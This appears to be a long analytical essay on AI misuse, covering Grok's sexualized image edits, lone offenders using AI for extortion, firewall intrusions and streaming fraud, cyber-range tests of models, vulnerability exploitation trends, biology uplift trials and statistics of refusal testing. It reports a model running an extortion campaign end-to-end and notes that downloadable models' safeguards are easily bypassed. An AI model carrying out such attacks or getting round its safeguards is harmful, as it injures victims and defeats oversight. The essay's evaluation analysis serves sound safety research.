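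Limiting how much each person can upload would help show whether a surge in uploads comes from a few people or many. Suppose an online archive of scientific papers receives 40,000 a month, twice as many as two years earlier, and then limits each submitter to two a month. If a few people sending dozens of papers each had caused most of the growth, the total should fall sharply. If it rose to 42,000 the next month instead, the growth probably came from many people who each sent one or two.

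Even that result could be misleading, because a prolific team could have a co-author submit its third paper, or the limit might start in a busy month. If 500 people had each been sending five papers a month, the limit would remove 1,500 papers, and submissions from everyone else would have to grow by about 9% to bring the total to 42,000. Doubling in two years is only about 3% a month, so ordinary growth could not offset a loss of that size, but a seasonal rise or help from co-authors could.

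### Banned accounts

Companies that ban misusers know how much each account did, but a count of bans alone is weak evidence of how concentrated the misuse was. In January X told the Indian government that it had blocked about 3,500 items and permanently deleted more than 600 accounts, according to government sources in Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's X 'Admits' Mistake Over Grok Obscenity* (2026). If all the blocked items came from those accounts, they had posted an average of about six each. But the 600 may be the heaviest users or the ones that officials complained about. The 3,500 items are also about 0.1% of CCDH's estimate of 3 million.

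The number of bans also depends on how hard a company looks for misuse. Vergnolle cites internal documents saying that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. A bigger team would presumably have banned more accounts even if misuse had stayed the same. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026) notes that Musk talked about punishing users who asked for illegal content, not about stopping Grok from making it. Punishment can work well against a handful of heavy offenders, but it is a much weaker defence when a large share of the images comes from people who each make one request.

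### Why a count of images is not a measure of harm

CCDH's figure of 3 million images includes both adults in swimsuits and children in sexualized poses. The images of children are less than 1% of the total, but most people would say they account for a larger share of the harm. The total also doesn't reflect how cruel some of the other images were. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* describes Grok adding a bikini to an image of the corpse of a woman whom an immigration agent had killed, and accepting a prompt to put a Holocaust survivor in a swastika bikini.

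Harm also depends on who sees an image and how long it stays online. Cui and colleagues found that fakes of ordinary people on 4chan rarely left the thread where they first appeared, so some victims may never learn of them. On X, a fake could appear directly below the victim's own post, where people who knew her could see it. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualized images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on 15 January, a week after the sampling period ended.

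Counting images may also overstate the role of heavy users. Fontana and colleagues found that people often edited a picture in small steps, changing the clothes, then the pose, then the fabric. A user with 34 requests may have edited one photograph of one victim 34 times, while 34 users with one request each may have targeted 34 different people. Bloomberg interviewed a 23-year-old student who had posted a picture of herself and her boyfriend in a bar. Two strangers, who may each have made only one request, asked Grok to edit it. The first asked it to remove the boyfriend and put her in a bikini, and the second asked it to replace the bikini with dental floss.

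If a small group made most of the images of children or most of the violent ones, weighting images by severity could attribute more of the harm to that group than a simple count does. Testing this would require a record of how many people each account targeted and how badly, which is much harder to compile than a count of images.

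## Reports of lone offenders working with AI

Companies and prosecutors sometimes publish reports of individual cases that describe what an offender did and to whom. In three recent cases, one person or a very small group did work that would probably once have taken a team. AI took over a different part of the work in each case, so the cases support different parts of the claim about the malicious few.

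### Seventeen victims in a month

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a hacker had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort money from them. According to The Japan Times (2025), the victims included government bodies, health care providers, emergency services and religious institutions, and the hacker broke into all of them within about a month. The ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in cryptocurrency. If each of the 17 received one, the hacker demanded between $1.3 million and $8.5 million in total, but may have been paid less.

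Jacob Klein, who runs Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. Klein thinks a sophisticated attacker can now do alone what might have taken a team of them. He is describing people who already have skill, so the case is better evidence for the scale effect than for the ability claim. With AI, this hacker apparently didn't have to find accomplices or share the money with them.

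Seventeen organizations in a month is about one every two days, which is fast for one person if each victim holds different records. The highest demand was nearly seven times the lowest, which would fit Carlini and colleagues' prediction that criminals would use models to estimate what each victim might pay. A person could also have set the amounts by hand.

### Six hundred firewalls

The second case involved less skill. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, an attacker broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls, about 15 a day. These devices control the traffic entering and leaving a network. CRN's *AI Let ‘Unsophisticated’ Hacker Breach 600 Fortinet Firewalls, AWS Says* reports that Amazon's threat intelligence team attributed the break-ins to a Russian-speaking person or small group with limited technical ability and no state backing. The firewalls were in 55 countries, which suggests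 that the attacker took whatever was easy to get into rather than picking particular targets.

Amazon's security chief said AI is "lowering the barrier to entry" (the ability claim) and letting less sophisticated attackers "operate at greater scale" (the scale effect). This attacker may be an example of both, as someone who could not have done this before and then did it 600 times. If such people are rare, the case fits the view that a few offenders will do most of the damage, but if there are thousands of them, it fits the entry effect instead.

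The 600 firewalls can't be compared directly with the 17 extortion victims. One company may own several firewalls, and breaking into a firewall doesn't necessarily lead to a theft. Amazon's count measures access and includes no sum of money.

### Eight million dollars in royalties

From 2017 to 2024, Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, made money by uploading hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs to streaming services and having automated programs play them billions of times, according to Help Net Security's *Fake AI songs streamed billions of times, netting fraudster $10 million*. *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M* (Compton, 2026) reports that he used up to 10,000 fake listener accounts at a time. Smith agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64.

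AI did less here than in the extortion case. It generated the songs, and ordinary automation played them. But Smith could hardly have made the songs himself, since a band recording one a day would take more than 500 years to make 200,000. The money came from the pool used to pay other musicians, so each of them lost little and had little reason to notice.

Novaknown's *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (2026) says a music distributor flagged Smith's streams as abuse in March 2018 and warned him that October that it would pull his releases. Smith called the warning "absolutely wrong and crazy", and the payments continued for six years. Herley regards getting the money out as the hard part of online crime, but Smith didn't have to solve that problem because the streaming services routinely paid royalties.

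Smith pleaded guilty in March 2026 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, which carries up to five years in prison (Music Business Worldwide, *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m*). A conspiracy takes at least two people, so he had some help. A judge sentenced him to 18 months in October 2026 (US Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026). Prosecutors had wanted closer to four years (Cooke, *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*, 2026).

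Smith's case suggests that one man can run 10,000 accounts. The fraudulent plays that Deezer counts may therefore come from a handful of people, even if they seem to come from a crowd of listeners. But Smith and the extortionist were both after money, so neither is a clear example of malice.

### What it costs to break into a network

The extortionist used a model from 2025, and newer ones can do much more without human help. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures this with "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to break into alone. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The institute deliberately left a weak route into its earlier ranges, but planted none in Zero Energy. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models got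 in on every completed run.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time.

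A ransom of $75,000, the lowest demand in the 2025 extortion case, would pay for about 450 runs at $168 each. An extortionist could therefore fail hundreds of times for each victim who paid and still cover the cost of the model. Spammers work on the same principle, but breaking into a well-protected company used to cost far too much for this approach.

Real intrusions would probably cost more. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching for and responding to intruders. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access than the institute intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. The range was smaller than most corporate networks and had no real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer ways in. If these differences made a real intrusion twenty times as expensive,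 one payment of $75,000 would still cover 22 attempts.

It's harder to say how much cheaper this is than hiring people, because nobody has published what a team of human experts would charge to break into the same network. Thesis9 points out that the institute spent five months building the range, so when some news coverage compared this with the model's five hours, it was comparing the time to build a test with the time to pass it.

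The institute also tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards on and keeps a more permissive version for approved security users, so an ordinary customer can't get this result just by paying $168. An offender would have to defeat the safeguards or find a model that lacks them.

The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports the AI Security Institute's finding that models anyone can download trail the best closed ones in cyber ability by four to seven months, and that users can easily bypass the downloadable models' safeguards. If that gap held, people could download a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra some time between March and June 2027. However, the institute cautions that its finding doesn't predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in ability.

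### More flaws, and somewhat more attacks

If attackers had mainly lacked cheap tools, attacks should have risen steeply in 2026. Researchers can look for such a rise in the public list of software flaws, which numbers each new flaw so that people know to fix it. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 new entries by 13 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025 by another count. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the surge to people searching for flaws with AI. But the share of flaws that attackers are known to have used has stayed at about 1.4%, according to VulnCheck.

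If attackers use a constant share of known flaws, the number they use doubles when the total doubles. At 1.4%, they would use about 670 of 48,000 flaws and about 1,400 of 100,000. Network defenders care about the number of flaws attackers use, not the percentage.

The share of recorded flaws that are exploited has fallen since late 2023, when it peaked at 2.7%, according to Garrity (2026) in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* puts the share at 1.9% in the first half of 2025 and 1.4% a year later. Garrity found 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of recorded flaws grew by 45%.

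By June, attackers were using slightly more flaws than before, but not nearly twice as many. The trend after June is less clear. The list grew by roughly 65,000 flaws between July and mid-November. If attackers had used 1.4% of those, that would be about 900 more exploited flaws in four and a half months, compared with fewer than 500 in the previous six months. Either attacks sped up sharply in the autumn or the true share has fallen again.

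Other counts rose by very different amounts. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports figures from Talos, Cisco's security research unit. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports figures from Google's threat researchers. The security company Rapid7 (2026) counted only serious flaws.

| Who counted | Period | Recorded flaws | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
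| VulnCheck | First half of 2026, against the previous six months | up 45% | up 10% |
| Cisco Talos | Year to October 2026 | up 105% | up 37% |
| Google | January to August 2026 | monthly total doubled | 141, against 127 in all of 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Second quarter of 2026, against a year earlier | doubled | steady at about 40 |

Google's figures come to about 11 exploited flaws a month in 2025 and 18 a month in 2026, a rise of two-thirds. But exploitation grew more slowly than discovery in every row.

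Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of such figures, does not calculate the share of listed flaws that are exploited, because the official list has grown partly as a result of more organizations being allowed to issue flaw numbers. The falling share is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The counts of exploited flaws do not have this problem, and they have risen modestly or stayed level.

### Whether attackers are the scarce input

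One explanation is that attacks are limited by the number of attackers rather than the supply of tools. If a fixed number of people have the will and the time to break into computers, giving them twice as many flaws won't double their attacks. Garrity's figures on fast attacks fit this. Attackers used about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, close to the 196 that Garrity gives for 2024 and the 194 for 2025.

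The figures would look much the same, however, if attackers were plentiful and flaws had never been scarce, because an attacker who already has one way in gains little from a second. Many of the new flaws may also be useless to attackers. Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code, and of the 1,415 flaws that Microsoft fixed in October, attackers had used one. Well-intentioned researchers found many of the others first, and intruders can't use a flaw that everyone has patched.

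Garrity reports that the median time between a flaw's publication and the first known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in early 2026, but warns that attackers sometimes take years. Many of the flaws that researchers published in autumn 2026 have therefore not had time to be recorded as exploited.

A bigger problem is that these counts measure exploited flaws, not victims. A flaw adds one to the total whether an attacker uses it on one company or 10,000. If AI mainly lets each offender reach more people, the harm could multiply while the number of exploited flaws stayed level. The increase would show up in the number of victims per offender, which is available for the extortion and firewall cases.

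People willing to attack may well be scarce, but that would be little comfort, because total harm would then depend on how much each of them can do, and easier intrusion increases that. The slow growth in exploited flaws counts more heavily against the entry effect, because thousands of new attackers would probably have exploited more of the new flaws, unless most of them copied attacks that already worked.

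### Cases that never come to light

All three cases became public because someone noticed the offender. Smith had been offending for about a year when the distributor first flagged him, and he continued until 2024. Offenders who were more careful, or whose distributors paid less attention, are missing from the record. AI companies' reports also omit offenders who run downloaded models, and will probably omit more as those models improve.

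The first two accounts also come from companies with a commercial interest in how they are received. Anthropic makes the model that the extortionist used, and Amazon sells cloud computing and security services. A story about a dangerous hacker makes a company's product look powerful and the company look vigilant, but companies also have reason to keep quiet about embarrassing cases, so it isn't obvious which way the bias runs. The streaming case is better established because Smith admitted the fraud in court. Even there, the US Department of Justice exaggerated the technology's abilities. It calls the technology "super intelligence", a term researchers use for AI far beyond human ability, but Smith relied on bots to stream his songs.

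The reports also don't include the number of people who tried. One extortionist with 17 victims would be much more alarming if ten people had attempted the same thing that month than if 10,000 had tried and the rest had failed. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) also covers North Korean workers who used AI to get remote jobs by fraud, so readers who remember only the lone hacker will get a skewed idea of who misuses Claude.

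The comparison with the past is the weakest part. Klein's statement that such an operation would "maybe" have needed a team is an expert's guess. Lone offenders also operated on a huge scale before generative AI, as when a student filed 7.7 million fake comments in 2017. To find out whether AI is replacing teams, researchers would need to know how many people ran each extortion campaign before and after 2025. Court files could supply part of the answer because they list the defendants in each case, but cases can take years. Smith was sentenced more than eight years after the first warning about him.

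## Trials of whether AI helps novices do dangerous work

Nobody knows how many of the 17 organizations the extortionist would have broken into without AI. Researchers try to answer that kind of question with uplift trials, which compare volunteers with and without AI. Many of these trials are about biology, where one person might do the most damage in a single act. Two early ones were published in 2024. The research institute RAND had 15 teams plan a biological attack, and OpenAI gave similar planning tasks to 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Neither trial found a statistically significant gain from AI, meaning one that chance could not easily explain. Both used models from 2023, so their results are now mainly of historical interest.

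### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a real laboratory. Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people, most of them undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, everyone worked alone in four-hour sessions on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks or told them which materials to use.

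Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few finishers, the true effect could be anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. The AI group did better on most of the individual tasks, though, including one where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

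Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes 1, meaning no effect, but not 3, the gain that the imaginary tutor gave amateurs at each step. Models from mid-2025 probably didn't help the average novice nearly that much.

The trial was too small to show much more. Active Site had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but far fewer did. Hong and colleagues calculate that, given the internet group's success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

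Many participants also got less out of the models than they could have. Two in five never uploaded a photograph of their work to a model. The models often gave wrong answers on one core task, and beginners may not have been able to notice the errors. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube the most useful resource.

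### Tasks on a computer

AI made a much bigger difference to novices who never had to enter a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio, tested 57 people with little or no biology experience on eight sets of difficult problems. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (range 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts working without AI on three of the four tests that both groups took, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have lowered their scores.

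The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help, so some participants would have done better to copy a model's answer. Nearly 90% of participants said the models' safeguards gave them little trouble. But the sample is smaller than the total of 57 participants suggests, because ten people, with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, answered all the written and multiple-choice questions, and most of the other 47 did a single programming task each.

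*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. The two studies differ in too many other ways for a clean comparison, but the explanation is plausible because a person can know the correct laboratory technique and still lack the manual skill to do it. Fraud and computer intrusion involve no comparable physical work, so the larger figure may be the better guide to them.

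### Attack plans under an assigned persona

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports an Amazon study in which 527 non-experts planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. To get closer to a real attacker's point of view, the researchers gave each participant a profile of about one page describing a fictional attacker's life, motives and path to extremism. Three of the four scenarios featured a lone man with $7,500 who aimed to cause at least 100 casualties. The nuclear scenario featured a smuggler with apocalyptic beliefs and $75,000.

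One group wrote plans using only the internet, and another used an unreleased Amazon model from the start. A third group wrote a plan without the model, then revised it with the model. Specialists in weapons science and in terrorism scored the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

Amazon counted uplift as "material" only if, on at least one measure, the model raised the average score by at least 10% of the scale and the gain was statistically significant. Both new and revised plans had to meet this standard, and only the radiological plans did. Yet the specialists judged that the model's instructions were expert-level in 19% to 69% of the AI-assisted plans, depending on the type of weapon. People evidently received expert-level instructions without producing much better plans on average. Amazon then added safeguards and repeated the test, and the model no longer crossed the threshold.

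### Trials with later models

AI models have improved a great deal since mid-2025. The trials that use later models are small, and their participants write plans instead of working in a laboratory.

In April 2026 Anthropic reported a trial of its Claude Mythos Preview model with biologists who had PhDs but no weapons background. They had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for producing a virus. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 10 people who used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6 failures, while the 12 who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3. Even the best protocol in each group had two, so none of the protocols would have worked.

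Anthropic also ran a trial in which ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological attack. Anthropic would have treated even one credible plan as a warning sign if the model had substantially improved it, but the graders found no such plan. This rule suits a danger that comes from exceptional people, but ten participants is a very small group in which to find one.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which one participant largely determined a group's average score. Twenty people with no scientific training had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Ten used the company's new model, Beam, and ten used Kimi K3, both of which anyone can download. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero. The average was 6.6 with Kimi K3 and 0.4 with Beam, but one Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

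Reflection AI concludes from this that neither model gives novices material help, citing the small sample and the outlier. The small sample justifies caution, but the outlier needs further investigation. The median of zero describes the typical user, while the concern is about exceptional ones. The person who scored 56 may have been lucky, known more biology than the others, or been graded generously, since one expert marked all the plans. There was no group without AI, so nobody can tell how much of the score came from the model. Giving the same person a second task without AI would have been an easy way to learn more.

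These trials measure "uplift" against different baselines. Active Site compared AI with the internet, Reflection AI compared one model with another, and Anthropic says it measures uplift against the tools available in 2023. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) says the field has virtually no established standards. An internet-only comparison group is also becoming hard to arrange. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, warns that search engines now include AI, so people in that group may use it without meaning to.

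### What an average leaves out

Most of these results are average effects, or differences between the means of two groups. A gain of one percentage point could mean that everyone got slightly better, or that one person in a hundred went from certain failure to certain success. Only the second case is alarming if the danger comes from a few exceptional people.

Amazon's rule would miss such a change. If one person in a group of 45 goes from no chance of success to certain success and nobody else changes, the average rises by 2.2 percentage points. The rule requires ten, so five people would have to improve that much. The statistical test would also barely register the change, because it uses only the order of the scores and so treats a perfect top plan the same as one that scores just above the second best.

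An average of expert ratings has the same weakness. For biological plans written with AI, the lowest of the experts' average estimates of the chance of mass casualties was 2.6%. In a group of 45 to 49 people, that average could mean that every plan had about a 2.6% chance, or that one plan was almost sure to work and nearly all the others were hopeless.

Small groups of volunteers are also unlikely to include anyone exceptional. If a fraction p of people have a rare trait, the chance that a random group of n volunteers includes at least one of them is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

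| Group size | One person in 100 | One person in 1,000 | One person in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (one Reflection AI group) | 10% | 1% | 0.001% |
| 77 (Active Site's AI group) | 54% | 7% | 0.008% |
| 527 (everyone in Amazon's study) | 99% | 41% | 0.05% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 95% | 0.3% |

The 41% for Amazon is generous, because the study divided people among four types of weapon and about a third of them never used the model. For each type, participants wrote between 78 and 94 plans with AI, so the chance that a one-in-1,000 person wrote one of them is about 8%. Even if such a person did, their plan wouldn't show how much the AI had helped, because that requires a comparison with similar people who didn't use it. The participants who wrote a plan alone and then revised it with the model are more useful, because each person's two versions can be compared.

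The table assumes that volunteers are a random sample of the population. People who want to commit mass murder probably don't sign up for university-style experiments, so the true chance of including one is even lower than the table shows. But the table may understate the chance of including persistent people, because an eight-week trial seems to attract them. Of Active Site's 153 participants, 128 attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions.

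Volunteers in Active Site's trial had 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours, while the committed offenders in the output model spend 2,000 hours a year. Active Site also banned participants from studying the tasks at home, which an obsessive offender would surely do. Suppose that a novice who works for a month has a 1% chance of success without AI and a 2% chance with it. A one-month trial would show a difference of one percentage point. After two years of monthly attempts, the chances would be 21% and 38%, a difference of 17 points. With many more attempts, the gap would shrink again, because people would eventually succeed without AI too.

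A modest average effect can matter at the extremes even if everyone gains equally. Suppose ability follows a bell curve and only one person in about 32,000 can do a certain task. If AI raised everyone's ability by half a standard deviation, the typical person would move up to what used to be the 69th percentile and still be unable to do the task. But one person in 4,300 could do it, more than seven times as many as before. A trial with 77 people in each group would almost certainly record no successes in either.

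Hong and colleagues accept part of this criticism, writing that their results may not be appropriate as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk" and that people will probably get better at using AI. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such trials. They report a similar concern that researchers can't recruit real attackers, and that the students and professionals who stand in for them have different motives and incentives. Paskov and colleagues add that policy decisions often depend more on rare or hostile behaviour than on average effects, so readers can become overconfident when researchers don't explain whom they recruited.

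### The case for testing ordinary novices

The best defence of these trials is that people with extreme motives may otherwise be ordinary. Suppose that 1,000 people want to commit some atrocity and that their motive is unrelated to skill. As a group, they would be about as capable as 1,000 randomly chosen volunteers. If AI raises the volunteers' average success rate by five percentage points, it should also enable about 50 more of the would-be attackers to succeed. In that case, the average effect is what policymakers need to know, and the rarity of the motive doesn't matter.

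Attack records give this argument some support, since most ideologically motivated offenders in Binder's database had little technical ability. The argument fails if people with the motive also work much harder, or if AI helps hard workers more than others. Active Site's data show no clear sign that AI helps hard workers more. People who used the models more did no better, and AI didn't help noticeably more if a participant had higher reasoning scores, more biology experience or more practice with AI. But Hong and colleagues could check this on only one task, because too few people succeeded at the others. Some people may also have used the models more because they were stuck.

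Novices are also by far the largest group that AI could newly enable. In the earlier example, 100,000 people in a billion already had the skill to cause a catastrophe. If AI gave that skill to just one novice in a thousand, it would add about a million more, ten times the existing number. But none of these trials could detect such an effect, because it would raise the average success rate by only 0.1 percentage points.

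Someone who can already do the work, by contrast, gains little from a model, however malicious they are. People who are nearly able to do it may gain more. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, AI raised the accuracy of the PhD biologists' plans by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by only 0.25, although both gains could have been due to chance. A novice may spend weeks following a bad answer that an expert might know to ignore.

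AI companies already seem to be shifting their attention from novices to experts. In an outside review of the risk decision for Claude Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR notes that Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known weapons. Anthropic's remaining question is whether a model can replace expert researchers or greatly speed them up. MCNAIR wants the company to run larger tests with human participants.

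Luca Righetti, a senior author on the Active Site study, defends novice trials but thinks they cover only one danger. In an article for METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, he says the study's result surprised most specialists, led several people to lower their estimates of the risk, and settled a dispute among experts about how well novices do without AI. He wants researchers to start designing trials with teams of experts now, because such teams are harder to recruit and success at original research is harder to define.

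The results were a considerable surprise to specialists and skilled forecasters, who had predicted that 12% of people without AI and 27% of people with it would finish the core tasks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters also thought that a fivefold gain from AI in a future trial would go with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They evidently believe that average effects matter, but that other obstacles would prevent much of the gain from adding to the risk.

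### What a tail-focused trial would need

Recruiting more people would be very expensive. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. At that price, a trial with 3,000 people in each group would cost about $75 million, although the real figure should be lower because many costs are fixed. The AI group would have a 95% chance of including a one-in-1,000 person, but would probably include only about three.

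Screening people first would be much cheaper. Researchers could give thousands of volunteers a long, harmless puzzle online and invite to the trial only those who kept working on it after most had given up. They would then randomly assign these people to work with or without AI. The random assignment has to come after the screening for the two groups to be comparable.

Recruiting unusually persistent people could also make a trial more sensitive. Without AI, 6.6% of Active Site's novices finished the core tasks. A trial would need roughly 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from that rate. If 20% of persistent people could succeed without AI, about 80 in each group would be enough. Nobody knows whether persistence would raise success that much, but a small pilot could test this.

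Participants would also need a reason to try as hard as an attacker would. Active Site paid people by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol. Most people who answered Zhang and colleagues' written questions got an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* says that the right incentives may change performance dramatically. A prize of, say, $20,000 for finishing would probably keep more people working through repeated failures.

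Prizes would also encourage cheating. Zhang and colleagues argue that their participants had little reason to use AI secretly because their pay didn't depend on the result. With a large prize at stake, anyone in the internet group would be tempted to ask a chatbot at home. Researchers could reduce this temptation by setting a separate prize for each group, so that nobody competes against people with AI, and by supervising the work. But supervision conflicts with letting people study at all hours, so researchers may have to choose between imitating an attacker realistically and making sure the internet group doesn't use AI.

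A trial's results also depend on how long participants have had to learn to use AI. Active Site gave everyone four hours of training. One expert Paskov and colleagues interviewed expects that a complete beginner would gain little from AI but might succeed after six months of practice. Another points out that companies often want to know how well people will use a model years after its release, while a trial measures how well they use it now. A tail-focused trial could narrow that gap by recruiting people who already use AI heavily, or by letting an AI specialist build tools for the participants.

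In Anthropic's virus trial, Mythos Preview working alone averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the biologists who used it. If models keep doing better alone than with a novice's help, skill at using them may matter less. A lazy user who lets the model do everything could then match a diligent one, and they would differ mainly in what they asked it to do.

Trials should report the full range of scores, especially the highest. Zhang and colleagues show the average of the top half alongside the overall average. A trial could also report the scores of the top 5%, or the number of people who got within one step of finishing. Comparing only the best score in each group can mislead, because larger groups tend to have higher top scores. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 12 people will typically be about 1.6 standard deviations above average, and the best of six about 1.3, even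 if AI makes no difference. Groups of equal size would avoid this problem.

Researchers would also have to check whether a top scorer was skilled or lucky. They could give the best few participants a second task, some with AI and some without, and study closely how they worked. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), based on a pilot study, argues that uplift trials should aim for detailed descriptions of how people use AI, not for statistical power. This approach seems right for working out how one exceptional person succeeded, though not for estimating how much AI helps novices in general.

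Reporting results by skill level would show whether AI helps beginners more than people who are already capable. A trial could give the same task to groups of novices, biology students and working scientists. If novices gained most, AI would be increasing the number of people who could attempt an attack. If scientists gained most, the few people already close to that ability would deserve more attention. Each group would have to be large enough for its own comparison, so such a trial might cost several times as much as one with only novices.

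Money may not be the main obstacle. According to METR's article, skilled staff are scarcer, and four people worked on the Active Site trial for more than a year. Companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four leading models came out while the trial was running. Righetti therefore proposes separate trials about every six months, whose results would help researchers judge the quicker tests that companies run on each model. He accepts that this would not work for a release that nobody can reverse, such as a model that people have already downloaded.

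### Ethical limits

No ethics board would approve a trial that recruited people who want to kill and equipped them to do it, so participants must pose no obvious danger and the task must be a harmless substitute for the real one. Amazon gave participants personas that described an attacker's reasons, but reading a persona does not make someone willing to spend years on mass murder. Gupta and colleagues say that researchers must never allow anyone to carry out attack plans, so experts can only estimate whether the plans would work.

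Even harmless tasks carry some risk, because the laboratory skills they teach can also be used to do harm. Active Site's novices learned by working on their own, and some became competent. A trial that recruited obsessive people and rewarded them until they succeeded would teach those skills to people chosen for the trait that makes an attacker hard to stop. Researchers could vet participants and choose tasks that are difficult in the same way but useless to an attacker. Both precautions would make the trial safer but its results less relevant to a real attack.

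Publishing the results is also risky, because the best plan a participant produces is both the most informative result of a tail-focused trial and the most dangerous to release. Reflection AI left several key requirements out of its rubric so that the rubric itself would not help anyone cause harm. Active Site had specialists in biosecurity and national security assess the risks before it published. But too much secrecy makes a trial impossible to judge. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that companies often don't even report whether participants had a day or a week.

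## Testing models for their rarest failures

Tests of a model on its own need no volunteers, so a company can run thousands of them in the few days before a release. Testers typically send the model a few hundred or a few thousand harmful requests and count how many it refuses. After release, users send it billions of queries a day. If a model refuses all of 1,000 test requests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, because a model with that rate would refuse all 1,000 about one time in twenty. Most users' queries are harmless, but at that rate a million harmful ones would produce 3,000 failures. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million harmful requests without a failure.

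Small differences in refusal rates also matter at this scale. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) compares success rates of 99.9% and 99.999%. Over a million harmful requests, a model fails 1,000 times at the lower rate and ten times at the higher one. A test of 1,000 requests barely distinguishes the two models, since the worse one would complete it without failure 37% of the time.

### What an average refusal rate hides

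Suppose two models each answer 0.1% of harmful requests. The first has a 0.1% chance of answering any harmful request, so someone would have to ask about 700 times for an even chance of getting an answer. The second always answers one particular request in every 1,000 and always refuses the rest, so anyone who finds a request it answers can get an answer every time. Real models are at least partly like the second, since *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* finds that their failures follow systematic patterns.

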